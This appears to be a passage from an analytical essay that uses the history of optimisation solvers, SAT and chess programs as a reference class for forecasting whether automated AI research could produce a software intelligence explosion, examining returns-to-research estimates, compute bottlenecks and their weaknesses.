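A better solver returns the same answer sooner, while a better language model can do things that earlier ones could not. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, contrasts GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly matched GPT-3.5 at a lower cost, with GPT-4, which was more capable. They consider new abilities much more important than lower costs.

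The closest parallel in solvers is the 149 MIPLIB instances that no old solver could finish within a day but the new ones could. This was a new ability for a user who needed an answer that day, although in principle the old program would have found the same answer given enough time. An old language model does not become a better one by running longer. If no amount of extra training would have let it match the newer model either, the efficiency gain has no finite value, as with the small MIP that branching alone can never solve.

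Machine learning also lacks a natural unit of progress. In Grace's results for programs that parse sentences, accuracy rose from 90% in 1992 to 93.2% in 2008, a small gain that nevertheless cut the error rate by about a third. Grace concluded in 2013 that many areas of machine learning showed steeply diminishing returns in percentage accuracy, just as neural networks were starting to transform the field. A forecast based on machine-learning data from that time could therefore have been worse than one based on solvers.

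#### Cheap and expensive experiments

A developer can test a new cutting plane on an ordinary computer, although a thorough test on thousands of problems takes many such computers. An idea for training language models may work in a small model and fail in a large one, or the reverse. One of the researchers behind *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes that techniques for large models often do worse than older methods when scaled down, and that few people try to make methods work well with little computing power. Solvers have a milder version of this problem, as MapleSat19's poor results on the 1999 computer suggest.

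Even so, many ideas in machine learning have not needed much hardware. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute developers used for each innovation in a catalogue. Half of the innovations would have been possible if developers had been limited to eight H100 chips, or to the compute that trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Among innovations that used significant resources, the requirements doubled every year.

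The breakthrough in image recognition in 2012 shows how hard it is to classify such cases. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, told one of Grace's contributors that the winning team had used his "good old convolutional net" with a few tricks. A very efficient program for graphics processors made the difference. It could train the network on one machine in about a week, so the team could spend eight months trying out improvements. These experiments were practical only because new hardware had arrived.

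#### Data

Unlike solvers, language models also need training data. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, models can instead generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that pass an automatic check. Machine learning in these areas is becoming more like solver development, where a program can check every answer. Machine learning in biology remains much less like it, because checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment.

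### The missing half of the record

To predict what more researchers would achieve, we need to know how many researchers produced the progress so far. The solver studies measure the progress but don't report how many people worked on each version, though the companies behind CPLEX and Gurobi had small teams. As Grace points out, even when a chess program belongs to one person, nobody knows how much time that person spent on it or how many of the ideas came from others.

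*Estimating Idea Production* tries to fill this gap by using a standard model from economics:

growth rate of efficiency = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of the software and I is the research effort. A larger β means the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster, and a larger λ means extra effort helps more. The constant θ sets the overall pace. The ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles once.

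The value of r matters if AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Forethought's 2025 report illustrates this with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Suppose two papers are enough to double efficiency, so that the same computers can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two of them finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows down. The dividing line is four papers, which corresponds to r = 1. If twice as many researchers produce twice as much, each doubling takes

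2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The last column below applies this formula to the estimates in *Estimating Idea Production*:

| Field | Estimate of r | Uncertainty | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.825 | standard error 0.15 | 1.16 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.2 to 3.1 | 0.95 |
| Image recognition | 1.44 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 0.81 |
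| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.5 to 3.7 | 0.78 |
| SAT | 3.54 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 0.61 |

The ranges are 90% intervals. Taken at face value, the chess estimates imply that progress would gradually slow down, while the SAT estimates imply an explosion. Hardware and algorithms contributed similar amounts in both fields, so we can't infer from the split how much extra researchers would add.

The estimates are also fragile. For every field except chess, the researchers had only a single average rate of progress, and they measured effort by counting the people who had published papers on the subject. That count may include an academic who uses LP to schedule buses, but it omits a Gurobi developer who publishes nothing.

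A more basic flaw in the SAT estimate is that it assumes hardware and algorithms contributed equally, so it cannot be evidence that they did. The researchers had no measured speedup, so they assumed that hardware doubled in speed every two years and relied on the time leap paper's conclusion that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

Chess has much better data, but its measure of effort is the number of tests that Stockfish's developers run each day. More tests require more computers as well as more ideas, so this r does not isolate human effort. It also depends on the method of estimation, since simply dividing the growth rate of efficiency (55% a year) by that of tests (23%) gives an r of 2.4 instead of 0.825.

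### Solvers in models of AI research

Several recent forecasts nevertheless depend on these figures. Forethought uses the chess, SAT and LP estimates alongside those from machine learning, and compares AI with the wide range of textbook algorithms in Sherry and Thompson's survey. It concludes that r is probably above 1, so software progress could speed up even with fixed hardware. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, sets its default returns to software research at 1.25, based on the results in *Estimating Idea Production* for fields such as image recognition and chess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also cites the chess, SAT and LP results, but finds the evidence inconclusive. It still considers explosive growth plausible enough to prepare for.

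These works do not independently support one another. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, another model from 2025, states that it and Eth and Davidson's model both draw heavily on the same set of estimates. An error in the SAT or LP figure would affect all of these works.

The researchers who produced the estimates are more cautious than some people who use them. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the most weight to chess, where r is slightly below 1, and calls this weak evidence against an explosion. It also notes that software and hardware have historically improved at similar rates, which suggests that software progress may depend on hardware. If so, the equal contributions of hardware and algorithms that make solvers look like a useful precedent are also a reason to doubt that software could advance rapidly without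 better hardware.

The newest work, by Chan and colleagues, relies less on solvers. Its main calculation uses three subfields of AI, with central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed that high and nothing else held progress back, AI research would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1. Chan and colleagues also warn that computing power grew rapidly during the period they studied, so r may include gains that were possible only because of the extra compute.

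The estimates themselves come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, who show how large this problem could be. They consider a company where research compute grows at a rate of 1.3, labour at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1. Suppose compute accounts for two thirds of the research effort and labour for one third. Total effort then grows at

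(2/3 × 1.3) + (1/3 × 0.85) = 1.15

and the return to all effort is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96. If only labour can grow, just a third of this remains, so r is about 0.32. Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments would settle the question better than more historical data, for example by giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets.

### What if hardware stood still?

Hardware kept improving throughout the solver record. Running old and new programs on one computer keeps the hardware constant for the test, but the new programs' developers had better computers every year. The closest example of progress without new hardware is the jump in speed with CPLEX 6.5, which came from a backlog of old ideas, and such a backlog eventually runs out.

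Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when software progress could accelerate on a fixed stock of computers. The answer depends on whether additional researchers can substitute for experiments. Suppose every idea needs a day of testing on the only available computer. A hundred times as many researchers would have more ideas, and perhaps choose better ones to test, but they could still test only one a day.

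If thinking can replace experiments easily enough, r > 1 is sufficient for an explosion. Otherwise, fixed compute caps research effort, no matter how many researchers there are. An explosion then requires each improvement to make the next one so much easier that even a human team of constant size would progress faster and faster. Solvers offer some evidence against this, because annual gains from LP algorithms fell from 66% to 12% even though the number of people publishing on LP appears to have grown.

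Nobody knows which case applies to machine learning. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data are evidence against a software-only explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. However, researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and might learn to do so more reliably. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that methods whose benefits grow with compute could support an argument for or against an explosion, depending on what else is assumed about how progress works.

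The record is even less informative about huge increases in research effort. The growth rates in *Estimating Idea Production* imply that the number of people publishing on SAT grew about sixfold in 21 years, and on LP about fourfold in 20. Chan and colleagues expect that the AI research workforce could grow 100-fold within months or years after full automation. They note that economists have tested these models mainly on growth of a few percent a year. At some point extra researchers help less, because some problems have to be solved in order.

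SATLUTION is the nearest thing to a direct observation. Its AI agents modestly improved on the best SAT solvers of 2025, but they had a large cluster for testing, so the experiment does not show what they could have done with less hardware.

### Checking the forecast against machine learning

We can test the reference class by making the forecast that someone could have made in 2013. Grace had found that gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, which on a log scale means between the square root of the hardware factor and the whole of it. The table applies this range to the period from 2012 to 2023, for each meaning of "hardware". The measured gains are those of Gundlach and colleagues and of *Algorithmic progress in language models*:

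| Meaning of "hardware" | Hardware factor | Forecast for algorithms | Measured gain from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that double in performance every two years | 45 | 7 to 45 | 3,360 to 22,000 |
| All training compute | about 10 million | 3,200 to 10 million | 3,360 to 22,000 |

If the baseline is better chips, the closest match to the solver studies, the forecast is far too low. If the baseline is all training compute, the measured gains fall near the bottom of the forecast range. But that range is so wide that the forecast would have been hard to get wrong, and the forecaster would also have had to foresee the enormous rise in spending.

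Current rates give a similar result. Algorithms contributed 42% to 57% of the speedup in LP and MIP between about 2001 and 2020, measured in logs. If their share were the same in machine learning, chips that improve by 49% a year would imply an algorithmic gain of 1.3 to 1.7 times a year, and training compute that grows fivefold a year would imply 3.2 to 8.4 times. The recent estimate of about six times a year fits only the second range. Over five years, a gain of 1.7 times a year compounds to a factor of 14, and six times a year to nearly 7,800.

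The forecast is more accurate for a developer whose budget never grew. The rough interpolation from Gundlach and colleagues' figures suggests that algorithms and chips would have contributed about equally for such a developer, which is the top of Grace's range. Researchers could test this directly by training models at that budget with the methods of 2012 and 2023 and checking whether the newer methods are about 46 times more efficient, as the interpolation implies. The training runs need only about 10^17 operations, which a modern AI chip can perform in minutes.
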